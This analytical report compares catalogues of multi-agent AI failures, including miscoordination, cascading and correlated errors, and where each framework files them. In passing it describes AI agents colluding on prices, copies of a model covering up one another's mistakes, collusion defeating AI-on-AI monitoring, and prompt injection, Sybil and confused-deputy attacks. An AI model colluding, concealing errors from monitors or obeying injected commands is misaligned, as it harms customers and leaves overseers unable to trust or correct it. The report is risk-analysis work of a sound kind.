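Most of these are failures of competence among agents that are meant to work together. The authors chose this emphasis because, in July 2025, they thought most risks to organisations came from unreliable models rather than from models skilled at deception. They also excluded hostile agents and open markets, which leaves out conflict between different owners' agents and price-fixing between competing companies.

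Conflict can still arise within one organisation, because its parts can want different things. Suppose a company tells its finance agent to delay spending and its IT agent to equip new employees by their first day. The finance agent postpones buying a laptop, the IT agent books an engineer to install software on it, and the engineer and the new employee arrive to find no laptop. Reid and colleagues would class this under mixed motive dynamics. Hammond and colleagues would call it conflict if a different plan could have served one agent's objective better without harming the other's.

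Single ownership makes the problem easier to solve, since a manager can change both agents' instructions. If the agents belonged to two companies, neither company could do that alone. The exclusion is reasonable in a guide for one organisation, but a reader who treated the six failure modes as a complete list would miss most disputes between organisations.

The 2025 report also does not judge how severe a failure would be or what to do about it, on the grounds that this depends too much on how each organisation uses its agents.

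### Sorting by who can intervene

In August 2026 Gradient Institute extended its work to agents with different owners in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources released as the Australian AI Safety Institute's first publication. The report sorts failures first by how much governance the interacting agents share, because this determines who can fix a problem.

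Under "singular governance", one organisation controls every agent. Under "federated governance", several organisations agree to shared rules, or a company such as an online marketplace sets them for all participants. In "open environments", agents meet on public infrastructure without a central authority.

Within these three tiers, the report distinguishes four types of failure in how agents interact. According to a summary page, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), they are:

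- Miscoordination between cooperating agents.
- Propagation and contagion, in which errors, false beliefs, sensitive data or malicious instructions spread.
- Strategic and incentive failures, in which agents for different parties pursue different interests and produce conflict or collusion.
- Infrastructure and environment failures, in which groups of agents damage the systems, markets or resources they share.

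The main concerns under singular governance are miscoordination and propagation. Strategic failures also become a concern when agents represent different organisations, and infrastructure failures become especially important in open environments. In a Sybil attack, for example, a malicious agent could register several false identities and have them vouch for one another, so that a reputation system recommends it to strangers.

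Reid and colleagues illustrate miscoordination with a travel booking. A contractor asks a company chatbot to arrange a trip to Sydney, and the chatbot sends a plain-text request to a booking agent without saying where the contractor will leave from. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive based at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. With a structured form, the empty field for the departure airport would have prompted the agent to ask. Reid and colleagues cite one study in which miscoordination, defined broadly to include withholding information and failing to ask for clarification, caused about a third of failures in multi-agent systems.

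A similar failure can appear again in a higher tier. Agents from two companies might both fill in a field called "delivery date", with one company meaning the day the goods leave the warehouse and the other the day they arrive. The 2026 report treats this confusion between companies as a separate failure mode. That seems justified, because a single company can correct its own forms, but two companies would have to agree on a definition.

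The tier can also change without the company noticing. If a customer uses an AI agent to contact a customer-service system built for people, the system now includes an agent that the company does not control. Reid and colleagues warn organisations about this. The correct heading for a failure may therefore depend on whether a person or an agent contacted the system, which the company's records might not show.

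Besides failures between agents, the 2026 report includes failures in the way organisations govern them. These fall into four groups:

- Attribution: investigators cannot establish which agent caused an outcome, or which person was responsible for that agent.
- Authorisation: an agent acts without valid permission, or keeps running after the agent that created it has stopped.
- Oversight: agents act too quickly for people to review their decisions, or people cannot follow the reasoning behind them.
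- Evaluation: every agent passes its own test, but the system as a whole still fails.

These categories cover much of what Hammond and colleagues leave to their chapter on implications. They also overlap predictably with the failures between agents. If a misunderstanding leads to a wrong booking and nobody can tell which agent caused it, the company has had a communication failure and an attribution failure. The two need separate entries because an accurate log would help the company find the cause but would not have prevented the booking.

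Some entries only loosely fit the definition of a multi-agent failure. "Context leakage" occurs when information that belongs to one person or organisation appears in work for another. Reid and colleagues cite leakage rates of about 40% when AI systems summarised meetings with several participants, even with explicit instructions to protect privacy. But a single agent that serves several people could make this mistake on its own. It becomes a multi-agent failure if, for example, a second agent receives the private information and passes it on. The 40% figure is therefore weak evidence about interactions between agents.

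Reid and colleagues use a wider scope, but they do not directly analyse interactions between two consumers' agents, and they leave out cases in which the people behind an agent break the rules they agreed to. Two pricing agents that learn to collude without instructions are in scope, but the case appears to be out of scope if two managers break a marketplace's rules by privately agreeing to fix prices and telling their agents to do it. Customers pay the same inflated prices either way. A catalogue of misuse would be more likely to list the managers' case.

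### Where a security list fits

For guidance on single agents, Reid and colleagues refer readers to other documents, including the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026* from OWASP, an organisation known for its lists of common software security risks.

A document that another catalogue describes as guidance for single agents can still cover failures that involve two agents. Reid and colleagues, for example, draw on the OWASP list when they discuss the "confused deputy", in which an agent without permission to do something asks an agent that has permission, and the second agent assumes that the request is legitimate. An agent that is not allowed to issue refunds could ask the payments agent to issue one. Neither agent could cause the harm in this way alone, so the case meets the definition of a multi-agent failure.

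A security perspective also has limits, because a list that covered only attacks and misuse of access would leave out some failures. Hammond and colleagues describe security as preventing harm to a given entity, and safety as preventing harm caused by one. In their driving experiment, an ambulance could not get through even though nobody attacked the cars or misused a permission.

### The same name in different roles

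The three specialist reports disagree about which of their terms describe failures and which describe causes. The table follows five ideas through all three.

| Idea | Cooperative AI Foundation, 2025 | Gradient Institute, 2025 | Gradient Institute, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity bias | No heading of its own | Failure mode | Risk factor |
| Shared weaknesses of similar models | Instance of a risk factor | Failure mode | Risk factor |
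| Mixed motives | Part of the definition of conflict | Failure mode | Risk factor |
| Poor understanding of other agents | Addressed by proposed research on miscoordination | Failure mode | Mechanism behind communication failures |
| Destabilising dynamics | Risk factor | Not among the six failure modes | Failure mode |

Gradient's 2026 report separates risk factors from failures, which its 2025 report did not. An organisation can successfully use agents that tend to agree with each other. The failure occurs when the agents settle on a wrong answer, which Reid and colleagues now call "false consensus". They now list conformity bias, the tendency to agree, as one of its causes.

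"Destabilising dynamics" is harder to reconcile. Hammond and colleagues use the term for feedback between agents that can lead to conflict or other harm. In the 2026 Gradient report, it is an outcome that several risk factors can produce, including agents making the same decision at the same time. Both uses make sense because an unstable market has an earlier cause and can itself cause further losses.

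Matching entries in these reports by name alone would pair a cause in one report with a failure in another. A useful mapping between the reports would therefore record each entry's role as well as its name, and allow an entry to be both a failure and a cause of the next failure.

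## Where do the International AI Safety Report and other society-wide frameworks put these failures?

Hammond et al. and the Gradient researchers wrote whole reports about interacting agents. The International AI Safety Report covers risks from voice-clone scams to biological weapons, and it discusses interacting agents mainly in a few paragraphs on reliability. Other frameworks for society-wide risk put such failures elsewhere. One sorts harms by who is accountable for them, and two others separate risks from their sources.

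### Eight headings, none of them about interaction

The International AI Safety Report sorts risks into three groups by how the harm comes about. Someone may use AI to do harm on purpose, an AI system may fail or behave unexpectedly, or the harm may follow from the widespread use of AI across society. The 2026 edition has eight headings across these groups.

| Group | Headings in the 2026 edition |
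|---|---|
| Malicious use | AI-generated content and criminal activity; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Reliability challenges; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market impacts; risks to human autonomy |

Bengio and colleagues note that the groups are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. They chose to focus on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, so the lack of a heading for a danger does not mean they think it is unimportant.

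Neither the eight headings nor the executive summary mentions interaction between agents. The summary explains only that agents act on their own, which leaves people less time to intervene, so a minister who reads no further will not learn that agents can also cause harm by interacting with each other.

The International AI Safety Report lists multi-agent failures under "Reliability challenges", in a table of five kinds of failure. Three can affect any AI system: made-up facts, basic reasoning errors, and mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. The other two are failures in using tools and multi-agent system failure, which the table describes as "miscoordination and conflict".

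The table's only example of multi-agent failure is a group of agents that cannot manage shared resources because each agent's incentives clash with the good of the group. Hammond and colleagues would call that conflict, since the agents' goals differ. The table has no example of miscoordination or collusion, although the introduction to the same section names all three.

A longer passage describes several agents reviewing the research literature. A lead agent splits the question into parts and gives each to a subagent, and the subagents search at the same time. This is faster than using one agent, but errors can spread. For instance, one subagent might invent a study, and the lead agent, which never saw the search results, might base the next round of searches on it. Agents that share a base model or tool may also all make the same mistake.

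### How much evidence stands behind each passage

The International AI Safety Report also discusses related failures under other headings. The table lists where each passage appears and how many works it cites.

| Failure | Where the 2026 edition discusses it | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination and conflict | Reliability challenges | One example, on shared resources, plus general works |
| Errors that spread between agents | Reliability challenges | Six works |
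| Agents that fail alike because they share a model or tools | Reliability challenges | One work |
| Many applications that fail alike because they share a model | Technical and institutional challenges, in the chapter on risk management | Six works |
| Collusion | Reliability challenges, in the introduction and among the evidence gaps | Two works, no example |
| Agents hijacked by hidden instructions | Cyberattacks, and again under reliability challenges | Three works in each place, one of them in both |
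| Difficulty in finding out when and how a failure occurred | Reliability challenges, as a problem for policymakers | One work |

These counts are a rough guide, because a citation may refer to an experiment or only to an argument. One work is cited in the rows for miscoordination, conflict, collusion and the spread of errors, so an auditor should not treat these as four separate bodies of evidence.

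Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence of multi-agent failures in deployed systems. Researchers have studied groups of agents in conventional software for years, but it is unclear how far their findings apply to agents based on language models. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report covers work published before December 2025, and its survey of 67 deployed agents dates from December 2024. Bengio and colleagues note that more agents are now in use, and that these risks may grow as multi-agent systems become more common. The shortage of evidence is therefore a poor guide to how common such failures will be once agents regularly interact.

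Bengio and colleagues note that a well-known measure of progress, the length of the software tasks that an agent can complete, uses tasks that leave out coordination between agents. An agent could improve steadily on that measure without anyone learning how it behaves in a group.

The International AI Safety Report's chapter on risk management includes a method better suited to these failures. In system safety analysis, engineers study how hazards can arise from interactions between a system's parts, as well as from the failure of a single part. Engineers applying it to the catering companies' purchasing agents would examine the rule that let each agent treat the others' copies of a price as confirmation, which a test of each agent's arithmetic would miss.

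### When the agents do what their owners want

Bengio and colleagues define reliability as the extent to which a system works as its developer or user intends. The misread oil price fits well as a reliability failure under that definition, since no caterer intended to run out of oil.

Collusion fits it badly. When the pricing agents of two petrol stations learn to keep prices high, both owners make more money, and each agent has done what its user wanted. Drivers pay more, but they are neither the developer nor the user. Conflict raises the same problem, because an agent that hides its owner's price limit from a rival may be negotiating as intended.

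"Malicious use" does not fit the petrol stations either, because neither owner set out to harm anyone. Such pricing might meet the definition of systemic risk if it became widespread, but neither of the two systemic headings covers it. Collusion therefore appears under a heading whose definition excludes some of the clearest cases.

Other cases of collusion would fit better under "Loss of control", which covers situations where one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. One remedy that Bengio and colleagues list there is to have some AI systems oversee others. But they discuss collusion under reliability, so someone who reads only about loss of control won't learn that collusion could defeat this remedy.

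Theory of mind also appears under both subjects, with conflicting implications. Bengio and colleagues define it as the ability to infer and predict people's beliefs, motives and reasoning, and list it among the capabilities that could contribute to loss of control. The first Gradient report lists *deficient* theory of mind as a failure mode, because an agent that misjudges what other agents know will coordinate badly with them. If both failures depend on the same skill, a developer who improves it to prevent poor coordination may make loss of control more likely.

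### One attack in two places

Attacks through hidden instructions, which security researchers call prompt injection, appear under two headings in different groups. An attacker puts commands in a website or database, and an agent that reads them during its normal work then acts against its user's wishes.

The International AI Safety Report describes this failure under "Cyberattacks", in a box on AI systems as targets, and again under "Reliability challenges", in a box on failures that attackers cause deliberately. The mechanism, actors and harm are the same, so the two entries count as one failure under the test of sameness. The repetition is evidently deliberate, since the second box refers readers back to the section on cyberattacks. It reflects a difficulty with the report's three groups, because the same event involves both a malicious attacker and a malfunctioning agent.

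Both boxes describe an attack on one system. Neither covers the hijacked agent passing the instructions to other agents, which would make the event a multi-agent failure.

### What moved after the 2025 edition

The 2025 edition also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, and it had a heading under systemic risks for market concentration and single points of failure. A single point of failure is a part whose breakdown stops everything that depends on it. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope for the 2026 edition after a consultation, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a new United Nations scientific panel.

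The 2026 edition moves single points of failure from the risks to the chapter on risk management, where they are one of ten challenges for policymakers, in a group about institutions and coordination. It argues that a small number of models support applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, so one fault can affect all of them. Models from different developers may also share weaknesses, because they seem to process information in similar ways. A hospital that buys a second system as a backup may therefore get less protection than it expects.

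The new position is odd, because Bengio and colleagues define systemic risks as those that result from widespread deployment. A fault that disables many hospitals at once because they all use one model fits that definition at least as well as the loss of critical thinking skills, which they count as a systemic risk. Anyone who uses the eight risk headings as a checklist will now miss this kind of fault.

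The International AI Safety Report also uses the verb "propagate" for two different kinds of failure, which can mislead readers. In the passage on single points of failure, it describes faults that spread from a model to the applications that use it. Under reliability, it describes errors that pass from one agent to another. The first is not a multi-agent failure by the definition used here, because the applications need never exchange anything.

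The 2026 edition could change the MIT repository in the opposite direction. The repository has no entry from the 2025 edition under multi-agent risks. The 2026 edition's table of reliability issues names multi-agent failure as a category, so if the team adds that edition, a coder will be able to list the category under multi-agent risks.

### When nobody is clearly accountable

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) aims to be an exhaustive taxonomy of the ways AI could harm a whole society. Critch and Russell observed that most technical papers on such risks concentrated on a single advanced system with the wrong goals, and they wanted to include harms with other origins. They sort risks with a decision tree whose questions concern the people behind the technology and what they are accountable for, rather than the kind of damage.

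Their first type is harm from diffuse responsibility, where so many people contribute to an outcome that nobody in particular is accountable for it. In one of their stories, competing companies hand over more and more of their management to AI because doing so is more profitable, and the automated companies increasingly do business with one another. Eventually the companies are so productive, and people depend on them so heavily, that nobody can shut them down, even though they are using up resources people need to live.

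Each firm has a reason to automate, because a firm that refused would lose business to its rivals and wouldn't stop them from automating. An inspector might find that any one firm's software worked as designed. The harm comes from what the firms do together, which makes this a multi-agent failure. Hammond and colleagues would probably classify it as conflict, the category they use for fishing fleets that empty a shared sea.

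The 2026 International AI Safety Report has no obvious heading for the story. Bengio and colleagues limit their section on loss of control to what they call active scenarios. A footnote distinguishes these from passive scenarios, in which people lose control because they rely on AI too much, and refers readers to the section on human autonomy. That section is mostly about individuals, such as doctors who become worse at detecting tumours after months of AI assistance. The report mentions that such effects could build up across economic and political systems, but calls this highly speculative.

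Sorting by accountability also differs from how the 2026 Gradient report treats attribution. In that report, better records would help investigators find the person responsible. In the story of the automated companies, even perfect records might show only that thousands of people had each contributed a little, so the remedy would have to be a rule that binds all the firms at once.

But diffuse responsibility and interaction between agents can each occur without the other. If one company owned all three of the kitchens that ran out of oil, it would clearly be accountable, and the failure would no longer belong to Critch and Russell's first type, even though the price would have spread in the same way. Conversely, if hundreds of volunteers built a model together and a single copy of it caused harm on its own, responsibility would be diffuse without any agents having interacted.

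A crosswalk that equated this first type with "multi-agent risks" would therefore misclassify some cases in both directions. Omitting any match would also mislead readers. Slattery and colleagues list nothing from *TASRA* under multi-agent risks, so anyone who searches their repository by that heading will miss the automated companies.

### Thirteen categories and fifty sources

Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, built their headings from academic literature. (The MIT repository lists the work under 2025.) They adopted the EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk and searched the databases Web of Science, Scopus and MyHein. Three reviewers independently screened the titles and abstracts, settled disagreements by discussion, and reduced 1,781 documents to 86.

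From these they drew 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 sources of that risk. The categories are control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare. The sources include gaps in knowledge, unclear responsibility, AI networks that people cannot see into, and the speed at which AI operates.

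Most of the categories are things that could be harmed, and the sources are possible causes of that harm. A market crash caused by trading agents would go under "economy", whose description includes instability in the financial system. An arms race between military agents would go under "security". The agents' speed and the lack of a clearly responsible party would be sources in both cases. One source can contribute to several categories, so adding the 13 categories to the 50 sources would not give 63 separate risks.

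None of the 13 categories is about interaction between AI systems. But the MIT repository lists at least one entry from this taxonomy under multi-agent risks, which suggests that interaction is one of the 50 sources of risk. If so, the repository treats it as the same kind of thing as the failures in Hammond and colleagues' report, although Uuk and colleagues classified it as a source of risk rather than a category.

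Uuk and colleagues' document search may have limited what they could learn about interaction. They tested two search strategies and chose the one that returned more relevant results, about 25% of those sampled compared with 13% for the other. It combined terms for AI with phrases such as "catastrophic risk", "systemic harm" and "societal impact", but no search term referred to multiple agents. The search would miss an economist's paper on pricing algorithms that learn to collude unless the paper also used one of those phrases to describe the harm.

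The published taxonomy is also a first version, based on a rapid review that recorded which risks and sources each document discussed. The researchers planned a more thorough coding later, and did not judge whether any of the risks was plausible. They conclude that systemic risks tend to build up gradually rather than strike suddenly, which fits labour markets and public trust much better than the 2010 flash crash, which was over in minutes.

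Several people worked on more than one of these catalogues. Carina Prunkl, a lead writer of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, also co-wrote Uuk and colleagues' taxonomy, as did two members of the report's writing group and Peter Slattery of the MIT repository. Stuart Russell, co-author of *TASRA*, was a senior adviser to the 2026 report, and Lewis Hammond informally reviewed it. Such overlap is to be expected in a small field, but when two of the catalogues use the same terms, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had no contributors in common.

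### A source of risk in the EU's Code of Practice

Uuk and colleagues took their distinction between risks and sources partly from the EU AI Act. One of the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, includes "the effects of interaction and tool use", such as the capacity to control physical systems, among its examples of what can contribute to systemic risk. The wording does not make clear whether the interaction is with other AI systems or only with equipment and people.

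The *Code of Practice for GPAI*, which companies can sign, turns the Act's duties for general-purpose AI into more specific commitments. According to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page, its safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The chapter's drafters wrote on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

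The Code names four systemic risks for these companies to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; offensive cyber operations; and harmful manipulation. An appendix covers the sources of these risks. A summary by the law firm BCLP, *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, divides the sources into a model's capabilities, such as the ability to evade human oversight, and its propensities, the ways it tends to behave. Propensities include misalignment with human intent, unreliable performance and disregard for the law. Under this scheme, a tendency to collude, miscoordinate or come into conflict with other AI systems is a propensity, and therefore a source of systemic risk rather than a systemic risk in itself.

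The difference affects how a company responds to a test result. If a developer finds that copies of its model cover up one another's mistakes, it has to ask whether this tendency makes one of the systemic risks more likely or more severe, but it does not have to decide how much collusion is acceptable in general. If customers use one copy of the model to monitor another, the tendency probably does make loss of control more likely or more severe, and the developer would need to act.

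If the same tendency only led shops' pricing agents to overcharge for petrol, none of the four named risks would obviously apply. The appendix's list of systemic risks is not exhaustive, so the developer could still identify a large enough effect on the economy as a further risk, but it would have to make the case for doing so itself.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) also covers one model at a time. Its safety chapter applies to models, not to the AI systems that businesses build with them. The Code does include a principle that companies should consider the other software a model may be integrated into, as far as they can reasonably foresee it. A developer can foresee that customers will run several copies of its model together, but it can hardly test the model against every agent that other companies will release next year. If two agents that run on smaller models fail together,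 the chapter may not apply to either developer.

BCLP's summary gives a deadline of two days for reporting an incident if a model has led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. These deadlines depend on the harm, so a cascade of errors among agents that shut down a power grid would have to be reported because of the blackout. But each developer would first have to work out whether its own model had led to the disruption, which is especially difficult when several models each contributed part of the error.

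### Stability as something to test for

A companion report to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) groups ten principles for managing the risks of agents by stage of work. The sixth, "Multi-Agent Stability", is under testing and deployment, next to principles on validated deployment and resilience against attackers. "Traceable Identity", which is relevant to working out which agent did what, is a separate principle under design and development.

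Those headings name properties a system should have, while the other frameworks name harms, causes or responsible parties. A developer who followed those headings would check whether a group of agents stays stable before releasing it, without first deciding whether the danger was a malfunction, a systemic risk or a source of systemic risk.

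## Under how many headings do cascading and correlated failures appear?

A developer checking whether a group of agents stays stable has to look for both cascading failures, in which an error passes from agent to agent, and correlated failures, in which the agents all share a flaw but nothing passes between them.

The risks of cascading and correlated failures are calculated differently, and a measure that prevents one kind of failure may do nothing about the other. The two can look identical to the affected business, because in both cases many agents make the same mistake on the same day. Several catalogues list them side by side, and a few entries cover both.

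### How an error multiplies

Whether an error spreads or fades depends mainly on how many further agents each failing agent causes to fail, on average. Errors tend to multiply if that number is above one and die out if it is below one.

Suppose a large network of purchasing agents shares price quotes. Each agent sends its quotes to four others, and an agent that receives a wrong price accepts it 30% of the time. Each error then causes an average of 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 further errors, so one wrong price leads to about 6 new errors in the tenth round of quotes and about 38 in the twentieth. If a stricter check halves the acceptance rate to 15%, each error causes an average of 0.6 more, and one wrong price leads to an average of 2.5 errors in total, including the first.

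These are averages, and chance matters a lot in the early rounds. Even at 1.2, about 60% of wrong prices die out because too few agents happen to accept them. A tester who plants one wrong price will therefore usually see it disappear and may conclude that the network is safe. Five such tests would all miss the problem about 8% of the time.

The calculation assumes that agents rarely receive the same wrong price twice. In the example of the three catering companies, agents received the wrong price for cooking oil more than once, and each repetition made it look better confirmed. The acceptance rate can therefore rise as an error spreads, so a network that seems safely below the threshold may later cross it.

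Above the threshold, a large network is little safer than a small one. Hammond and colleagues describe a study in which the number of steps a malicious image needed to compromise a whole network grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of compromised agents doubled at every step, for example, it would take about 20 steps to compromise a million agents and about 30 to compromise a billion.

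The threshold is based on how many agents a cascade reaches, not how much damage it does, and a cascade can be expensive without reaching many agents. In an invented example from Reid and colleagues' 2025 report, a manufacturer's forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". A procurement agent places rush orders for the materials, a planning agent moves workers from other products and books overtime, and a logistics agent reserves trucks and warehouses in three states. The error reaches only three more agents, but the company has committed millions before a manager notices.

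### A hundred articles, rewritten eight times

Hammond and colleagues tested how well facts are preserved as text passes through a chain of models. They took 100 BuzzFeed news articles and had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each. They then had GPT-3.5 rewrite each article repeatedly in various styles, such as a humorous one or one for teenagers. After each rewrite, a new copy of GPT-3.5 answered the questions and GPT-4 marked the answers.

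The share of correct answers fell from about 96% at the start to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. If the damage was equal each time, each rewrite lost about 6% of the remaining correct answers. An editor who checked a single rewrite might well accept that loss, but over eight rewrites it added up to more than a third of the original answers.

The experiment is stronger evidence of lost information than of spreading falsehoods, because the score falls whether a rewrite states something false or leaves a detail out. A humorous article for teenagers may leave details out for good reason. The experiment had no human editors for comparison, so it does not show that models are worse at this than people.

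In addition, GPT-3.5 did all the rewriting, so some of the loss may come from a weakness in that model that affected every step. In that case, the experiment contains a shared flaw as well as a cascade. Repeating it with a different model at each step would help separate the two.

### Ten copies and ten independent models

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer on 5% of tasks. A company could run ten copies of it, or ten different models that each have the same error rate but make their mistakes independently. The table compares the two, assuming the copies always agree.

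| Result on one task | Ten copies of one model | Ten independent models |
|---|---|---|
| At least one is wrong | 5% | 40% |
| Six or more are wrong | 5% | About 1 in 360,000 |
| All ten are wrong | 5% | About 1 in 10 trillion |
| Average number wrong | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When ten models each have a 5% chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail together is 0.05^10 if their failures are independent. It stays at 5% if the models are copies, because whatever makes one copy fail makes the others fail too.

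Real copies do not always agree, because language models choose their words partly at random. But even a small shared flaw makes it much more likely that they all fail together. If only a tenth of each model's errors came from a flaw common to all ten, all ten would fail together on about one task in 200.

The last row of the table shows that correlation does not change the average number of mistakes. If ten unrelated offices each use one copy, and every mistake costs €100, their combined losses over many tasks will be about the same whether or not the mistakes are correlated. Correlation does harm when agents are supposed to check one another, or when they all act at once on something they share, such as a market. It counts as a multi-agent failure, as defined here, only in those cases.

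### How often different models make the same mistake

Recent measurements suggest that buying models from several developers protects a company from shared flaws less than it would if the models failed independently.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Counting all matching answers would be misleading, since two good models agree on most questions by being right. When both models are wrong on a question with three wrong options, random guessing would lead them to the same answer a third of the time.

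The study found that errors were substantially more correlated between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and between models that were individually more accurate. A company that replaces its weaker models with better ones may therefore end up with models that fail together more often.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and shows how shared errors can weaken a majority vote. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, so the vote missed a correct answer that was available on about 14% of them.

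A vote can also be less accurate than the best model because the other voters are weak, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If fifteen models were each right only 70% of the time and erred independently, the majority would be right about 95% of the time.

Part of the agreement comes from the questions, since even models with little in common may choose the same especially tempting wrong option. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Each model answers every question five times, and the researchers measure how often two models give the same wrong answer. They compare this with the rate they would expect given the two models' error rates and how often the other models' wrong answers to the same question coincide.

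The correction helps someone choose a second model, because it separates errors two models share because they are unusually similar from errors on questions that every model gets wrong. It matters less to someone relying on a vote, since the vote fails in either case.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, models from three different developers. Across 568 questions, the correlation between any two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation stayed about as high when the researchers removed questions whose answers the models might have seen in training.

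With an average error correlation of 0.77 and errors of similar size, averaging the three forecasts would reduce the variance of the error by about 15%, compared with 67% if the errors were independent. Averaging the three models is therefore equivalent to averaging about 1.2 independent ones.

Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. This is also true of people, whose errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. That range comes from separate research whose questions may have been easier or harder to predict, so the gap between models and people is only approximate.

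All four studies tested models that answered questions separately. They are good evidence that models from different developers share flaws, but they do not show how often those flaws cause harm among working agents.

### The flash crash as a precedent for both

The usual real-world precedent is the flash crash in the US stock market on 6 May 2010. Trading volume during the crash was almost eight times what it had been at the same time the previous day, partly because of high-speed trading programs. According to Hammond and colleagues, later research concluded that these programs contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary market imbalances but did not cause it.

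Hammond and colleagues use the crash as their main example of a feedback loop, in which one program's sales push the price down, other programs react by selling, and the price falls again. This is a cascade, with the market price as the link between programs. They describe a correlated failure in a footnote, which says that instability in such cases can also come from synchronisation, when programs with similar strategies all sell at once because they react to the same signal.

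Cascading and correlated failures are hard to tell apart in a market because traders all react to the same prices and also affect each other through them. An investigator could establish that no program sent another a message and still not know which mechanism did more damage. The crash is good evidence that automated traders can make a market unstable within minutes, but it doesn't show how much of the danger comes from links between traders and how much from their similarity.

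In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues compare only synchronised failures to flash crashes. They define "destabilising dynamics" as a surge when many agents independently respond to one signal at the same time. Flash crashes therefore serve as a precedent for an entry about feedback in one catalogue and an entry about simultaneous reactions in another.

### Twenty-four entries in six lists

The table shows where each catalogue lists the two mechanisms. It includes OWASP's list of security risks for agents, which has an entry called "Cascading Failures".

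| Catalogue | Something passes between agents | Agents share a flaw or react alike | Both in one entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond and colleagues, 2025 | Error propagation; cascading security failures; feedback loops | Homogeneity and correlated failures | Correlated and compounding failures |
| Slattery and colleagues, 2026 | 7.6, multi-agent risks; 2.2, security vulnerabilities and attacks | 7.3, lack of capability or robustness; 2.2 again, if attackers exploit the flaw | None |
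| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | Reliability challenges | Reliability challenges again; single points of failure | None |
| Reid and colleagues, 2025 | Cascading reliability failures; inter-agent communication failures; conformity bias | Monoculture collapse | None |
| Reid and colleagues, 2026 | Cascading reliability failures; cascading infection; cascading infection through shared infrastructure; conformity bias | Model monoculture; correlated decision-making at scale; destabilising dynamics | False consensus; evaluator false consensus |
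| OWASP, 2026 | Cascading failures | None by name | None |

Cascading and correlated failures appear under 24 headings, counting each entry once per catalogue. Another reader could reasonably reach a slightly different total, because some entries only partly concern these failures. The entry on inter-agent communication failures, for instance, covers both simple misunderstandings between two agents and small errors that build up along a chain.

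Hammond and colleagues list these failures in several parts of their report. Error propagation and correlated failures are both under network effects, and the entry that combines them is under implications for AI safety. Cascading security failures are under multi-agent security.

The MIT repository's short definition of subdomain 7.6, multi-agent risks, mentions cascading failures but not correlated ones. If an entry describes ten copies of a model all misreading the same document, a coder could easily assign it to 7.3, since its definition covers systems that fail to perform reliably. Someone who searched only under multi-agent risks would then find the cascading failures but miss many of the correlated ones.

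### Which of these are the same failure?

Twenty-four entries do not mean 24 failures. The table applies the test of sameness to the pairs that readers are most likely to confuse.

| Pair of entries | Relation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Error propagation and cascading reliability failures | One failure under two names | An agent accepts another agent's mistake and passes it on |
| Error propagation and cascading security failures | One failure under two names if someone planted the error; otherwise two failures | The security entry involves an attacker |
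| Cascading security failures and cascading infection | One failure under two names when malicious instructions copy themselves | The first entry also covers other attacks that spread |
| Subdomains 2.2 and 7.6 in the MIT repository | One failure under two names when an attack spreads between agents | Both definitions include security vulnerabilities |
| Homogeneity and correlated failures, and monoculture collapse | One failure under two names | Agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs |
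| Subdomains 7.3 and 7.6 in the MIT repository | A cause beside its effect | One agent's weakness supplies the error that then spreads |
| Single points of failure and monoculture collapse | A cause beside its effect | If few models are available, agents that work together are likelier to share one |
| Model monoculture and false consensus | A cause beside its effect | Similar agents can agree on the same wrong answer |
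| Destabilising dynamics in the Cooperative AI Foundation's report and in Gradient Institute's 2026 report | Two failures sharing a name | In the first, agents react to one another; in the second, they react to the same signal |
| Cascading failures in the OWASP list and in subdomain 7.6 | One failure under the same name, at least when an attack starts the cascade | An attack passes from agent to agent |

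Error propagation and cascading security failures overlap. Hammond and colleagues support both entries with the same three studies of attacks that spread between agents, because their description of error propagation includes errors that malicious agents introduce deliberately. An auditor who treated the two entries as separate would count both the failure and the evidence for it twice.

In its summary of Gradient Institute's 2025 report, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists several of the failure modes under plainer names. "Shared blind spots and repeated mistakes" appears to mean monoculture collapse, and "groupthink dynamics" appears to mean conformity bias.

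The department's summary also applies "cascading" to a different failure than the report does. The report uses the word for reliability failures, in which one agent's bad output misleads the rest. The summary uses it for communication breakdowns, and its item on reliability describes one agent's inconsistent performance derailing a complex process. A search for "cascading" would therefore find the report's reliability failures and the summary's communication breakdowns, but miss the summary's item on reliability, which belongs with the report's.

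### When catalogues merge cascade and correlation

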